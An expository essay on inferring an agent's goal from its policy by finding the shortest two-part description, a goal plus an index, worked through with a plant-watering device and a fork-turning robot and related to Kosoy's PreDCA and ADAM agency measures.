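# Inferring an agent's goal by finding the shortest two-part description of its policy

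## Why would a short description of behaviour reveal a goal?

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. One approach treats this as data compression. It looks for the description that begins with a goal and captures the agent's whole pattern of behaviour in the fewest bits, and it takes that goal to be the agent's own. The approach draws on statistics and on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Statisticians have chosen between hypotheses since the 1970s by how briefly each one lets them describe the data. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has, since 2020, proposed several formulas that rate a possible goal by how simple it is and how well the agent serves it.

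### Policies and what they score

A policy, written π, is a complete rule for what a system does after every possible history of actions and observations. Consider a device that looks after a pot plant for ten days. Each evening a soil sensor reads "dry" or "moist", and the device either waters the plant or does nothing. Each morning a camera shows the plant as either healthy or wilted. The policy must specify an action for every record of readings, waterings and pictures that could precede a decision, including records that will never occur. There are two possible records on the first evening, and the number grows eightfold each evening after that, for a total of 306,783,378 over the ten days. A full table of the device's choices, at one bit per choice, therefore takes about 307 million bits.

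A utility function, U, assigns a number to each history, such as the number of healthy mornings. A policy's utility also depends on how the world responds, and the environment prior, ζ, is a probability distribution over the ways it might respond. Suppose the soil is dry on half of all evenings, and the plant looks healthy the next morning exactly when the device watered dry soil or left moist soil alone. There is a 9/10 probability that the sensor is always right, and a 1/10 probability that its wires are crossed and it always reports the opposite.

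A policy's score on U is its expected value under ζ. Watering whenever the reading is "dry" scores 9 healthy mornings out of 10, and watering every evening scores 5. The best policy follows the reading on the first evening and then checks the first picture. If the plant is healthy, the policy keeps following the reading, and if the plant has wilted, the policy does the opposite of the reading from then on. This policy scores 0.9 for the first morning and 9 for the rest, for a total of 9.9.

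Any policy can be described as aiming at something, not just the last one, which seems to aim at a healthy plant. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves in one line that every policy is optimal for some reward function (a rule that assigns points at each step, with the total being the utility). One such function gives 0 points for any action the policy might take in the current situation and −1 for any other. The policy never loses a point, so no other policy can score higher, and if it is deterministic, any policy that behaves differently scores lower. A utility function like this, which only rewards doing exactly what the policy does, is called a degenerate utility function.

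The opposite failure is that some goals fit any policy. A reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with every policy, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) traces to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. Any policy can also be made to look optimal by choosing an environment prior in which departing from it causes a catastrophe. So "it maximises something" is as true of a rock as of a chess player, and gives no information about either.

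People who ascribe goals usually want more than this. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two tic-tac-toe players, one that searches through possible continuations of the game and one that looks up its moves in a table. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching player is still optimal, while the table loses to almost anybody. People ascribe goals to predict behaviour in new circumstances, and "trying to win" does that only for the searching player. The post doubts that acting according to its own entries counts as a goal for the table, and calls it "a weird complicated goal". How complicated a goal is can be defined precisely.

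### Codes and the price of a coincidence

A code is an agreement between a sender and a receiver about which string of bits stands for which object. When several strings follow one another, a prefix-free code lets the receiver tell where each one ends, because no codeword is the beginning of another. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald gives the example of three symbols a, b and c with the codewords 0, 10 and 11. If the last codeword were 01 instead, the code would no longer be prefix-free, and the string 010 could mean either a followed by b or c followed by a.

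Short codewords are scarce. A codeword of length L uses up a fraction 2^−L of all the long bit strings, namely those that begin with it. In a prefix-free code these fractions never overlap, so they add up to at most one:

Σ 2^−L(x) ≤ 1

This is the Kraft inequality. Conversely, for any list of whole-number lengths that satisfies it, there is a prefix-free code with those lengths. In the example, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, so a fourth symbol can't be added without lengthening an existing codeword.

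Probabilities also add up to one, which is why codes and probability distributions are nearly the same thing. Given a distribution P, the lengths −log₂ P(x), rounded up, satisfy the Kraft inequality. Conversely, a code with lengths L(x) gives numbers 2^−L(x) that behave as probabilities, though they may sum to less than one. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the two as interchangeable up to rounding. An event of probability p therefore takes −log₂ p bits to encode, which is three bits for one chance in eight and about twenty for one in a million. This holds even if x isn't actually drawn from P, since the distribution may just be a convenient way to write down a code.

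A short description can be evidence because it would rarely arise by chance. Suppose a baseline code assigns −log₂ P(x) bits to x, and a rival code, also prefix-free, assigns L(x) bits. Whenever the rival saves at least k bits, P(x) is at most 2^−k times 2^−L(x). Summing over all such x and applying the Kraft inequality shows that their total probability is at most 2^−k. If x were a random draw from the baseline, a saving of at least twenty bits would therefore occur less than once in a million draws. The argument requires the rival code to be fixed before x is seen. Otherwise, as Grünwald points out, one could let the string "1" stand for whatever happened.

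The most general choice of code is a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. Ten thousand bits that repeat 0001 have low complexity because a one-line loop prints them, but the results of ten thousand coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about ten thousand bits. Switching from one general-purpose language to another changes K(x) by at most a fixed number of bits, which depends on the two languages but not on x.

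Changing the description language changes K, the length of an object's shortest description, by at most a constant, which matters less for very long objects than for short ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that this constant can be arbitrarily large, and that some contrived language will express any chosen hypothesis as a single "0". The dependence on language and the fact that no program can compute K in general both limit what one can conclude from a difference of a few bits between two goals.

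### Descriptions in two parts

A two-part code states a hypothesis, then uses it to encode the data. For example, a passenger might note the minute at which each of a thousand buses reaches a stop. Recording one of the 1,440 minutes in a day takes about 10.5 bits, so the full list takes about 10,500 bits. But if the buses run to a timetable and always arrive 0 to 7 minutes late, the passenger can state the timetable once, in perhaps 200 bits, and then record each bus's lateness in 3 bits, for a total of about 3,200 bits. A "timetable" that lists the thousand actual arrival times would leave no lateness to record, but it would save nothing because stating it takes about 10,500 bits.

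The minimum description length (MDL) rule, which dates to 1978 work by the statistician Jorma Rissanen, is to choose the hypothesis H that minimises L(H) + L(D|H). Here L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data D using that hypothesis. The codes for both descriptions must be fixed before anyone looks at the data.

The second term rarely causes trouble, but the first does, because a hypothesis can be long in one reasonable code and short in another. Grünwald warns that this may make the procedure arbitrary, so he calls this version of MDL "crude". *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) presents the modern theory as an extension of both Bayesian and penalised-likelihood statistics, and one can follow it without mentioning compression. The crude version is still the natural place to start for goals,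 because one can state a goal first and then describe the behaviour given that goal.

In the watering device example, the data is the device's policy. The sender states a utility function, "count the healthy mornings", and the policy's score, 9.9. The receiver knows the environment prior, so it can work out which policies score at least that much. The sender then adds the bits needed to identify the device's policy among them. If few policies score that high, the goal and score already provide most of the information needed to identify the policy, so the second part is short.

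Suppose for the moment that every table of answers is equally probable, so that naming a policy outright takes 306,783,378 bits. The highest possible score is 9.9, and a policy reaches it only if it gives the same answer as the best policy at every record that can arise under the best policy. There are 4,090 of these records, with two on the first evening, eight on the second, and twice as many on each evening after that. The other entries can be anything without changing the score. The goal and the score together therefore fix 4,090 answers, and the sender saves 4,090 bits by leaving them out. If a program that counts healthy mornings takes 300 bits, the description is 3,790 bits shorter than naming the policy outright, minus the bits needed to state the score.

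The degenerate utility function fixes the same 4,090 answers. If the answers had no pattern, stating that function would take 4,090 bits, as many as it saves. But a short program generates the device's answers, so "reward agreement with this program" is a short utility function, and it saves nearly as much as the healthy-plant goal does. The problem is the assumption that all tables are equally probable. That baseline doesn't account for any regularity in behaviour, so any regularity can be mistaken for a goal.

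The remedy is a baseline distribution, ξ, that favours simple policies by giving a policy π a probability of roughly 2^−K(π). Naming the policy directly then takes about K(π) bits. As with the contrived timetable, a degenerate utility function saves nothing, because a short fixed program can recover the behaviour from it. Stating the function therefore takes at least as many bits as stating some policy that behaves the same way, up to a constant. It also becomes much harder for a genuine goal to shorten the description, since "the best policy for U" is itself a short program whenever a program can compute it.

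### Whether simplicity is enough

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no appeal to simplicity can solve this problem. They split a policy into a reward function and a planner, which is the process that turns the reward function into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. Any reward function is then compatible with any policy, because the planner might ignore the reward function. Preferring simple pairs does not help. Every compatible pair yields the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself, and degenerate pairs, such as those whose planner ignores the reward function, are almost that simple. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also produces a pair about as simple as the original, in which the agent is bad at pursuing the opposite of what it seemed to want.

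The two-part code avoids the reversal only by assuming that the agent is good at achieving its goal, which leaves no free choice of planner. On the utility function that counts wilted mornings, the watering device has the worst possible score. Every policy does at least as well, so stating that goal doesn't help the receiver rule out any policy and saves no bits. But if the device's builder had fitted the pump's switch the wrong way round, the code would identify wilting the plant as the device's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann hold that inference of this kind needs assumptions that observation alone cannot supply, and competence looks to me like a clear example.

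The pump example works only with the simpler device, which waters whenever the reading is "dry". With its switch reversed, that device averages nine wilted mornings out of ten. The best policy would recover after the first wilted picture and still score 9.1.

### Where the proposal comes from

In a 2020 note, Kosoy asked whether behaviour alone can show that a system has a goal, and which goal it has. She dismissed "optimal for some utility function" as vacuous, for the reason above. Under her replacement, a policy counts as goal-directed to degree g if every policy that does at least as well is at least g bits more complex than the utility function and the environment prior together. A degenerate utility function fails this test because it is as complex as the policy it rewards.

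In 2022 Kosoy used a related idea in a proposal for a safe AI system, Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. The system would identify its user, infer the user's utility function from what the user did before the system existed, and act to maximise that function. According to a summary of the proposal, *PreDCA*, a utility function is more probable if it is simpler and if a random policy is less likely to do at least as well on it as the agent does. The penalty for complexity is meant to rule out interpretations in which a table is "really good at being the exact table it is now". She has described this formula as a best guess after thinking about it briefly, and said that theorems about it would make her more confident.

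Her 2023 research agenda added the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM), which scores how far a policy can be read as pursuing a simply stated goal. The agenda also listed recovering an agent's utility function from its policy as an open problem.

The counting argument from the Kraft inequality shows that behaviour with a large saving in description length is very unlikely to be a random draw from the baseline. It doesn't show whether the agent pursues the utility function that produced the saving, or whether that function is only a compact summary of what the agent happens to do.

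## How is a policy written as a utility function plus an index?

A robot comes to twenty forks in a row and turns left or right at each one. Its observations don't affect its turns, so its policy is one of 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible lists of twenty turns. This robot turns left at the fifth and thirteenth forks and right at the others. If the baseline distribution makes every list equally probable, specifying its policy directly takes 20 bits, one per fork.

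A two-part code starts with a goal instead, such as "the number of right turns". The robot scores 18 on this utility function. One list scores 20, twenty lists score 19, and 190 lists score 18, because there are 190 ways to choose two forks out of twenty. So 211 policies do at least as well as the robot's. A receiver who knows the goal and the score can write out those 211 lists in an agreed order, and the sender only has to give the robot's place among them, which takes log₂ 211 = 7.7 bits. (A number between 1 and 211 sent on its own would take 8 bits. Fractions of a bit are the usual convention for comparing code lengths, since rounding up says nothing about the hypotheses.)

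If the goal takes 5 bits to state, the goal and the index together take 12.7 bits, 7.3 fewer than specifying the policy directly. This total doesn't include the bits the sender needs to tell the receiver the score.

### The two parts in general

Before seeing the policy, the sender and receiver agree on a programming language, an environment prior ζ and a baseline distribution ξ. The sender then describes the policy π in two parts.

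Part one is the shortest program that computes the utility function U, and it is K(U) bits long. The programs form a prefix-free code, so 2^−K(U) sums to at most one over all utility functions, and part one works like a prior that gives each goal a probability of about 2^−K(U). Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines a machine's intelligence by its performance across all computable environments, and gives simpler environments more weight in the same way.

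Part two is the index. Let S be the at-least-as-good set and ξ(S) its total baseline probability. The receiver already knows that π is in S, so the sender can drop the codewords for all policies outside S and shorten the others to fill the space. The policy's share of the probability in S is ξ(π)/ξ(S), and the index therefore takes

−log₂ [ξ(π)/ξ(S)] = −log₂ ξ(π) + log₂ ξ(S) bits.

The term −log₂ ξ(π) is the number of bits needed to name the policy directly. The term log₂ ξ(S) is zero or negative, because ξ(S) is at most one, so it subtracts the bits saved by knowing the goal and the score. The number of bits saved is g(π|U) = −log₂ ξ(S), which measures how much better than chance the policy does on U. If one policy in eight does at least as well, g is 3 bits. For the robot, ξ(S) is 211/1,048,576, or about one in 4,970, and g is 12.3 bits.

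Adding the two parts gives

total = K(U) − log₂ ξ(π) − g(π|U).

For the robot this is 5 + 20 − 12.3 = 12.7 bits, as before.

To decode the message, the receiver has to work out the expected utility of every policy. Nobody could do this for the watering device, which has 2^306,783,378 possible policies. Comparing goals only requires the lengths of the messages, which are well defined even when decoding is infeasible. But the number of policies is a problem for anyone who wants to calculate ξ(S) in practice.

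### Why the shortest code maximises Kosoy's weight

The policy is given, and the choice is between utility functions. Since −log₂ ξ(π) doesn't depend on U, it adds the same amount to every candidate's total. The utility function with the shortest total is therefore the one with the largest

saving = g(π|U) − K(U).

Raising 2 to the power of each side gives

2^saving = 2^−K(U) × 2^g(π|U) = 2^−K(U)/ξ(S).

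The right-hand side is the weight that Kosoy's PreDCA proposal gives to U as a candidate for the agent's utility function. A larger saving always means a larger weight, so before the threshold is applied, the utility function that gives the shortest two-part code also has the largest weight. A goal that shortens the description by ten more bits than another goal gets 1,024 times as much weight.

The argument requires only that ξ is the same distribution in the code and in the formula, and that it gives π a positive probability. It therefore holds for both the uniform baseline in the robot example and a baseline that favours simple policies, although the inferred goal may differ between them.

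The same quantity appears in Kosoy's 2023 research agenda, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, which lists two variants of her agency measure ADAM. The first, g′, is the maximum, over goals and environment priors, of log 1/ξ(S) minus the complexities of the goal and the prior. If both parties know the prior in advance, g′ is the largest saving that any utility function achieves. The second, g″, averages 1/ξ(S) over goals and priors drawn from a distribution that favours simple ones, then takes the logarithm. With the prior known, each goal contributes roughly 2^−K(U)/ξ(S) to the average, so g″ adds up the contributions of all goals, while g′ uses only the largest. A policy could therefore have a high g″ because a thousand different goals each fit it moderately well, in which case the high value would not support any one of them.

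ADAM measures the difficulty of doing as well as π by the complexity of the simplest policy in S, whereas the code uses the total probability of S. If the baseline probability of a policy is about 2^−K(π), the simplest policy in S contributes one term to ξ(S), and the other policies can only add to it. So −log₂ ξ(S) is at most the complexity of the simplest policy, up to a constant, and ADAM is at least as large as g′. The gap between them would be large if many policies of slightly higher complexity also did as well as π, since their combined probability could exceed that of the simplest one. The agenda lists as an open problem whether ADAM, g′ and g″ agree up to a constant.

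### What the code assumes about the agent

Code lengths and probabilities are nearly interchangeable, so the index implies a probability for the policy given the goal. For a fixed utility function and threshold, that probability is ξ(π)/ξ(S) if π is in S and zero otherwise. Drawing policies from the baseline ξ until one scores at least as high as the threshold gives the same distribution.

The baseline probability of each member of S is multiplied by the same factor, 1/ξ(S) = 2^g. If one member was three times as probable as another under the baseline, it remains three times as probable. For the robot, the probability of each list in the set rises from 1 in 1,048,576 to 1 in 211.

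This favours goals whose sets are small but still contain π. A rival goal might be "the number of right turns at the first ten forks". The robot scores 9 out of 10 on it, and 11 of the 1,024 possible patterns for the first ten turns do at least as well. The other ten turns can be anything, so S has 11 × 1,024 = 11,264 members, and the robot's policy has a probability of one in 11,264. Both goals fit the robot's behaviour, but counting all the right turns makes that behaviour 53 times more probable. The rival goal would have to be 5.7 bits shorter to state for the two total descriptions to be the same length.

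The probability of a policy jumps at the threshold and, apart from the baseline weights, is the same for every policy that reaches it. With the threshold at 18, a list of twenty right turns has the same probability as the robot's list, although it does better on the goal. Many methods for inferring rewards from behaviour instead assume a gradual preference for higher scores. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adapts one of these, the maximum causal entropy framework, to define a measure of goal-directedness for a known utility function or a whole class of them. Maximum entropy methods use the most spread-out distribution that reaches a given average score. For an average of 18 right turns, this is the distribution in which the robot turns right at each fork independently with probability 0.9.

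Under that distribution the robot's list has a probability of 0.9^18 × 0.1^2, or about 0.0015, and takes 9.4 bits to encode. The list with no left turns is 81 times as probable. The two-part code needs only 7.7 bits because it rules out all the lists with fewer than 18 right turns, while the gradual distribution keeps some probability for each of them. Neither length is complete, since the receiver of the gradual code would also have to know the figure 0.9. The two codes rest on different assumptions about agents. With a sharp threshold, the goal explains only the level that the agent reaches, while with the gradual distribution it also makes each further lapse less likely than the last.

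The factor 2^g is a likelihood ratio that compares π's probability among policies that do this well on U with its probability under the baseline. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, build a measure of goal-directedness from a similar ratio. In one version, they compare two ways of producing a policy: drawing a random reward function and then a near-optimal policy for it, or drawing a policy uniformly at random. They count a policy as more goal-directed the more likely the first procedure is to produce it, relative to the second. They estimate the ratio by training a classifier to guess which procedure produced a given policy. If the two procedures were equally likely beforehand and the classifier gives the first a probability p, the ratio is p/(1 − p).

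Because this averages over reward functions, the result is evidence that the policy serves some goal, but it doesn't identify the goal. Xu and Rivera mention that one could draw the reward functions from a distribution that favours simple ones, as Kosoy does. If one also replaced "near-optimal" with "at least as good as π" and drew from ξ in both procedures, the logarithm of their ratio would be g″ for a known environment prior.

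### The price of the threshold

The receiver can't reconstruct the set of 211 lists from the goal alone. "The number of right turns" defines 21 at-least-as-good sets, one for each score from 0 to 20, so the sender also has to specify the score. If all 21 scores get codewords of equal length, this takes log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits. That brings the robot's description to 17.1 bits and reduces the saving over naming the policy outright from 7.3 bits to 2.9.

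Sending a score in full can take many more bits than this. The score is an expected value, so it could have infinitely many decimal places, and sending it exactly might take more bits than the goal saves. The sender can avoid this by stating how exclusive the set is instead of stating the threshold.

For any one utility function, the at-least-as-good sets are nested, because lowering the threshold only adds policies. The sender can therefore round g down to a whole number n, and the receiver can take the largest of these sets whose baseline probability is at most 2^−n. This set contains S, and therefore π, because ξ(S) = 2^−g is at most 2^−n. Since n is less than one bit below g, the set is less than twice as probable as S, so using it in place of S lengthens the index by less than one bit.

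For the robot, g is 12.3 and n is 12. A probability of 2^−12 corresponds to 256 lists. There are 211 lists with at least 18 right turns and 1,351 with at least 17, so the receiver ends up with the same 211 lists as before.

The number n needs its own prefix-free code. It can't take just log₂ n bits, because each n would then use up a fraction 1/n of all long bit strings, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, while the Kraft inequality allows a total of at most one. A standard solution is to give the number of binary digits in n, then the digits themselves. With an efficient code for the number of digits, this takes log₂ n plus about 2 log₂ log₂ n bits. Since n is within one bit of g, the threshold takes about log₂ g bits plus these smaller terms.

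When g is large, sending it takes few bits relative to g. For the watering device on the uniform baseline, g is 4,090 and takes 18 bits to send, which reduces the saving from 3,790 bits to about 3,772. For a policy that does a million bits better than chance, sending g would take 28 bits.

The charge seldom changes which goal wins. It is only about one bit larger for a goal with g = 1,000 than for one with g = 500, so if the two are equally long to state, the goal with the higher g stays far ahead. The charge can change the order only when the goals' savings are within a bit or so of each other, which here would require the goal with g = 1,000 to take about 500 bits longer to state. The charge then favours the simpler goal, though a change of programming language could easily matter more.

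### Why the weights don't add up to one

The missing charge also shows up in the probabilities. Suppose there are N equally likely policies and no two have the same score on U. The policy that ranks r-th from the top has an at-least-as-good set with r members, so its weight ξ(π)/ξ(S) is (1/N)/(r/N) = 1/r. Adding up the weights of all the policies gives

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N ≈ ln N + 0.58.

For the robot's 1,048,576 policies, the weights would sum to 14.4. The probabilities of all policies given one goal should sum to one, so these weights are not a proper likelihood. The sum exceeds one because each policy gets a threshold fitted to its own score, as if the receiver already knew that score. If all policies shared a single threshold, the probabilities would sum to one.

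The weights have a smaller sum when policies tie. If the utility function is the number of right turns, the robot's possible policies have only 21 different scores, and the weights sum to 8.05. If the utility function is constant, all policies tie and the weights sum to exactly one.

When the number of policies is finite, the sum is at most 1 − ln ξ(B), where B is the set of best-scoring policies and ξ(B) is their total baseline probability. For each score, let p be the total baseline probability of the policies with that score, and let F be the probability of that score or a higher one. Together these policies contribute p/F to the sum. For every score below the best, p/F is at most ln[F/(F − p)], because x is never more than −ln(1 − x). Since F − p is the value of F for the next score up, the intermediate terms cancel and these logarithms add up to −ln ξ(B). The policies in B contribute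 exactly 1, which gives the limit.

Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into proper probabilities and lengthens the description by the logarithm of the sum. For the robot, this adds log₂ 8.05 = 3.0 bits, less than the 4.4 bits for naming a score. For the watering device, the best policies have a probability of 2^−4,090, so the sum is at most 2,836 and the extra length at most 11.5 bits. When there are infinitely many policies and no best score, the sum may be infinite, which makes dividing impossible. The sender must then add a number of bits that grows with g, such as the number needed to send n.

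Kosoy's formula omits this correction, which varies between goals. If we read the formula as Bayes' rule, with 2^−K(U) as the prior and ξ(π)/ξ(S) as the likelihood, it overweights counting right turns by a factor of 8.05 relative to the constant utility function. It generally overweights goals that give policies many finely graded scores more than goals with few scores. The effect is small compared with savings of hundreds or thousands of bits, but it makes the weights exaggerate the odds.

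The two-part code also wastes some bits. Once the receiver knows that the score is exactly 18, the 21 lists with higher scores are no longer possible, so the sender could save 0.15 bits by indexing the policy among 190 lists instead of 211. But this would remove the assumption that the agent is trying to score high. A robot that turned left at 18 forks would score 2 on the number of right turns, and 190 lists have exactly that score as well, so the code would describe both robots equally briefly with the goal of turning right. Keeping the better policies in the set prevents this, because the left-turning robot's policy must then be indexed among all lists with at least two right turns, which are 1,048,555 of the 1,048,576.

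### Comparing four goals for the same robot

To compare the robot's possible goals, the sender and receiver need a language that includes all of them. Suppose the language has a 1-bit codeword for the constant utility function and 5-bit codewords for the number of right turns and the number of left turns. It also has a codeword for each of the 1,048,576 degenerate utility functions, which give one point for a particular list of turns and nothing for any other list. The three shorter codewords use 1/2 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 9/16 of the codeword space. If the degenerate functions share the other 7/16 equally, each takes 21.2 bits, or 22 when rounded up to a whole number of bits.

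| Utility function | Bits to state it | Policies in S | Index | Total without threshold | Threshold | Total with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of right turns | 5 | 211 | 7.7 | 12.7 | 4.4 | 17.1 |
| Constant | 1 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| Exactly this list of turns | 22 | 1 | 0 | 22 | 1 | 23 |
| Number of left turns | 5 | 1,048,555 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 4.4 | 29.4 |

Only the number of right turns gives a description shorter than the 20 bits needed to name the policy directly. The constant function takes almost no bits to state, but the index then has to specify the whole policy. With the degenerate function, the index takes no bits, but stating the function means spelling out the policy, and the threshold takes another bit because there are two possible scores.

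The degenerate function takes 22 bits if the language has no abbreviations for lists with few left turns. With such abbreviations, its description could be about as short as the one that uses the number of right turns, as happened with the watering device on a uniform baseline. The example also doesn't show whether the two left turns are mistakes or part of the robot's goal, because including them in the goal as exceptions adds nearly as many bits as it removes from the index.

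Kosoy's weight 2^−K(U)/ξ(S) is 155 for counting right turns and 0.5 for the constant function, which gives odds of 311 to 1 in favor of counting right turns. Including the bits needed to specify the threshold lowers the odds to about 15 to 1.

The charge also raises the number of right turns a robot needs before the goal shortens its description. Without the charge, 15 right turns are enough, for a total of 19.4 bits, and about one random list in 48 does that well. With the 4.4-bit charge, a robot needs 17, for a total of 19.8 bits, and about one random list in 776 does that well.

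Even the robot with 18 right turns saves nothing if the sender uses the general-purpose code for whole numbers, which takes 8 bits to send n = 12 and brings the total to 20.7 bits. The 4.4-bit code works only because both parties know that there are 21 possible scores. Such details of the code can change the result for policies this short, but for the watering device they make a difference of only a few bits in several thousand.

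## Can a goal describe a policy in fewer bits than its shortest program?

Under a uniform baseline, as with the watering device, a degenerate utility function can save bits whenever the policy has a pattern. For example, if a robot turns right at all twenty forks, only one list of turns satisfies its degenerate function, so g is 20 bits. If a language with loops can state the function in 8 bits, the saving is 12 bits. With a thousand forks, g rises to 1,000 bits but the function is barely longer, so the saving is about 992 bits.

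With N forks, the degenerate function always has g = N. Its program needs little more than a program for the policy, so K(U) is at most K(π) plus a constant c, and

saving ≥ N − K(π) − c.

Apart from the constant, the right-hand side is the number of bits by which a program can compress the list of turns. This number is large for a robot that follows the binary digits of √2 and for a stone that stays put a million times.

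Readers of the 2022 summary of PreDCA raised this problem in the comments. One asked which baseline the formula uses. If it is uniform over sequences of actions, and a person takes more actions than there are bits in a description of their brain, then the most probable utility function assigns 1 to acting exactly as that brain would and 0 to anything else. A second reader agreed and argued that the problem was even worse. With m actions available at each step, this reader said, specifying one more action adds one symbol to the function's program but divides the probability of the at-least-as-good set by m, so the weight grows without limit whenever m is more than 2. This is a miscount, because a symbol that picks out one of m actions takes log₂ m bits, which cancels the gain. The weight grows only when a program can generate the actions from fewer bits than it takes to list them, as the first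 reader had assumed.

The second reader proposed fixing this with a baseline that favours simple policies. They argued that a simple goal would then have almost as high a g as the degenerate function, because the only policies that do better on the goal are too complex to have much probability. This baseline does deal with the degenerate function, but the claim about complex policies is harder to defend.

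### What a universal baseline leaves to save

To draw a policy from a universal baseline, one tosses a coin for each bit of a program, runs the program and takes the policy that it outputs. A particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^−L, so the shortest program for π gives it a probability of at least 2^−K(π). Other programs for π add to this. But if the policy has a finite table, as the robot and the watering device do, they raise the probability by at most a constant factor, by a standard result called the coding theorem. So −log₂ ξ(π) equals K(π) up to a constant, and the two-part description takes about

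K(U) + K(π) − g(π|U) bits.

Suppose a 400-bit program generates the watering device's answers. The at-least-as-good set for any goal contains the device's own policy, so the set's probability is at least about 2^−400 and g is at most about 400 bits. The program that counts healthy mornings takes 300 bits, so the saving falls from 3,790 bits under the uniform baseline to at most about 100 bits.

The best policy for U also belongs to the at-least-as-good set, wherever the threshold lies. If a program can compute expected scores, it can find this policy by going through every possible table and keeping the one that scores highest. The program consists of the program for U and a fixed part, c bits long, which does the searching and works out how the environment responds. Therefore

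ξ(S) ≥ 2^−(K(U) + c), so g(π|U) ≤ K(U) + c, and the saving is at most c.

If the fixed part takes 350 bits, no goal can save more than 350 bits, even if the goal takes a million bits to state and the policy serves it perfectly. A change of programming language could shift the result by a similar amount. The second reader was therefore wrong about simple goals in any environment that a program can compute. The policies that do better on such a goal include the best one, which is about as simple as the goal.

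The same limit applies to every code that a computer can decode, whether or not it uses goals. A decoder combined with a message that it decodes into π is itself a program that outputs π, so the message must be at least K(π) bits long, minus the length of the decoder. A goal can be shorter than the shortest program by more than a constant only if the receiver can do something that no program can do, or if the baseline includes a penalty for computation that the receiver can do without penalty.

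Kosoy ran into this limit in her 2020 note. She wanted to require that a goal-directed policy be much more complex than its utility function U and environment prior ζ. But "the optimal policy for U and ζ" is itself a description of the policy, with length K(U) + K(ζ) plus a constant. She at first concluded that the definition had to count computing time as well as program length. She later corrected this, noting that program length is enough when no program can compute the environment prior, because then no program can follow that short description.

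### Environments that no program can compute

ADAM relies on a Solomonoff prior, ζ_M, which mixes all the environments that programs can simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs in a general-purpose language M. The prior has a short definition, but calculating it exactly would require knowing which programs eventually halt, which no program can determine in every case.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy defines ADAM as

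g(π) = sup over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ].

Here π′ ranges over the at-least-as-good set S for U and ζ_M, and K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both U and M. The supremum, written "sup", is the smallest number that no value in the bracket exceeds. ADAM's g(π) describes a policy on its own, while g(π|U) measures how well the policy does on a particular goal U.

The variant g′ uses the total probability of S instead of its simplest member:

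g′(π) = sup over U and M of [ −log₂ ξ(S) − K(U, M) ].

The first term is g(π|U), and the second is the number of bits needed to state the goal and the language that fixes the environment prior. So g′ is the most bits the two-part code can save when the sender must state the prior as well as the goal. Since the simplest policy in S contributes only part of ξ(S), g ≥ g′ up to a constant.

A third version, g₀, treats the environment prior as known:

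g₀(π) = sup over U of [ min K(π′) − K(U) ].

Kosoy's candidates for the policy's goal are the utility functions that reach or nearly reach this supremum, and there may be several. The degenerate function typically isn't one of them, because stating it takes about K(π) bits, which reduces the bracket to about zero. Changing the language used to measure K shifts g₀ by at most a constant if ζ stays the same.

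A computable policy can't have an ADAM score much above K(π), because the policy is in its own at-least-as-good set and K(U, M) is never negative. Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, always acts to maximise expected utility under a Solomonoff prior. Its score is infinite because, for a suitable goal, no program can match its performance, while the goal has a finite description. Changing the programming language alters any policy's ADAM score by at most a constant. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence lacks this property, and in some contrived languages the top-scoring agent repeats one action forever, because the language makes every other action look disastrous.

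A simpler uncomputable environment shows where the saving in bits comes from. A quiz machine displays every program of up to n bits, one after another, and asks whether each one ever halts. A green lamp flashes after each correct answer, and the goal is to get as many flashes as possible. To answer every question correctly, a player needs only the number of these programs that halt. It can run them all in parallel until that many have halted, and the rest never will.

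The count has about n bits, and no much shorter program can replace it. A program with all the answers could run the halting programs, collect their outputs and print a string missing from the collection. No program of up to n bits prints that string, so this program must be at least about n bits long. With n = 10,000, every perfect player needs a program of about 10,000 bits, and g is about 10,000. If the goal and the quiz rules take 500 bits, the saving is about 9,500 bits.

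No computer could decode this message, though, since the receiver would have to know which programs halt. Kosoy notes that a program can approximate the Solomonoff prior using some digits of Chaitin's constant, a number that encodes which programs halt, but storing these digits makes the program longer. Computable policies can earn a high score by storing such information. She can show that some computable policies, with no limit on their complexity, have an ADAM score close to K(π). For g′ she knows only that the scores have no upper limit, which is one reason she slightly prefers g.

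### Powerful optimisers with short programs

Few real agents are complex because of facts about which programs halt. A commenter on Kosoy's agenda argued that ADAM therefore gives low scores to some policies that are very good at pursuing a goal. The commenter considered an explicit optimiser, a program that contains a utility function Û and approximates AIXI by searching up to some limit n. The program's length is K(Û) + K(n) plus a constant c for the search routine, and a higher limit brings its behaviour closer to AIXI's.

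An enormous limit can have a short description. The Ackermann function A(k, k) grows so fast that nobody could write out A(4, 4) in digits, but specifying A(k, k) takes only about log₂ k bits plus a constant, which can be included in c. The optimiser with this limit is therefore only about c + log₂ k bits longer than its goal.

Let U be the goal that gives the optimiser its ADAM score. If K(U) is at least K(Û) − c, the score is at most

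K(π) − K(U) ≤ 2c + log₂ k,

because the optimiser belongs to its own at-least-as-good set. If U is simpler than that, one can put U in place of Û in the same program. The commenter assumed that the new optimiser does at least as well on U as the old one, which is plausible because U is now what it searches for. Its length is K(U) + c + log₂ k, so the score is at most c + log₂ k.

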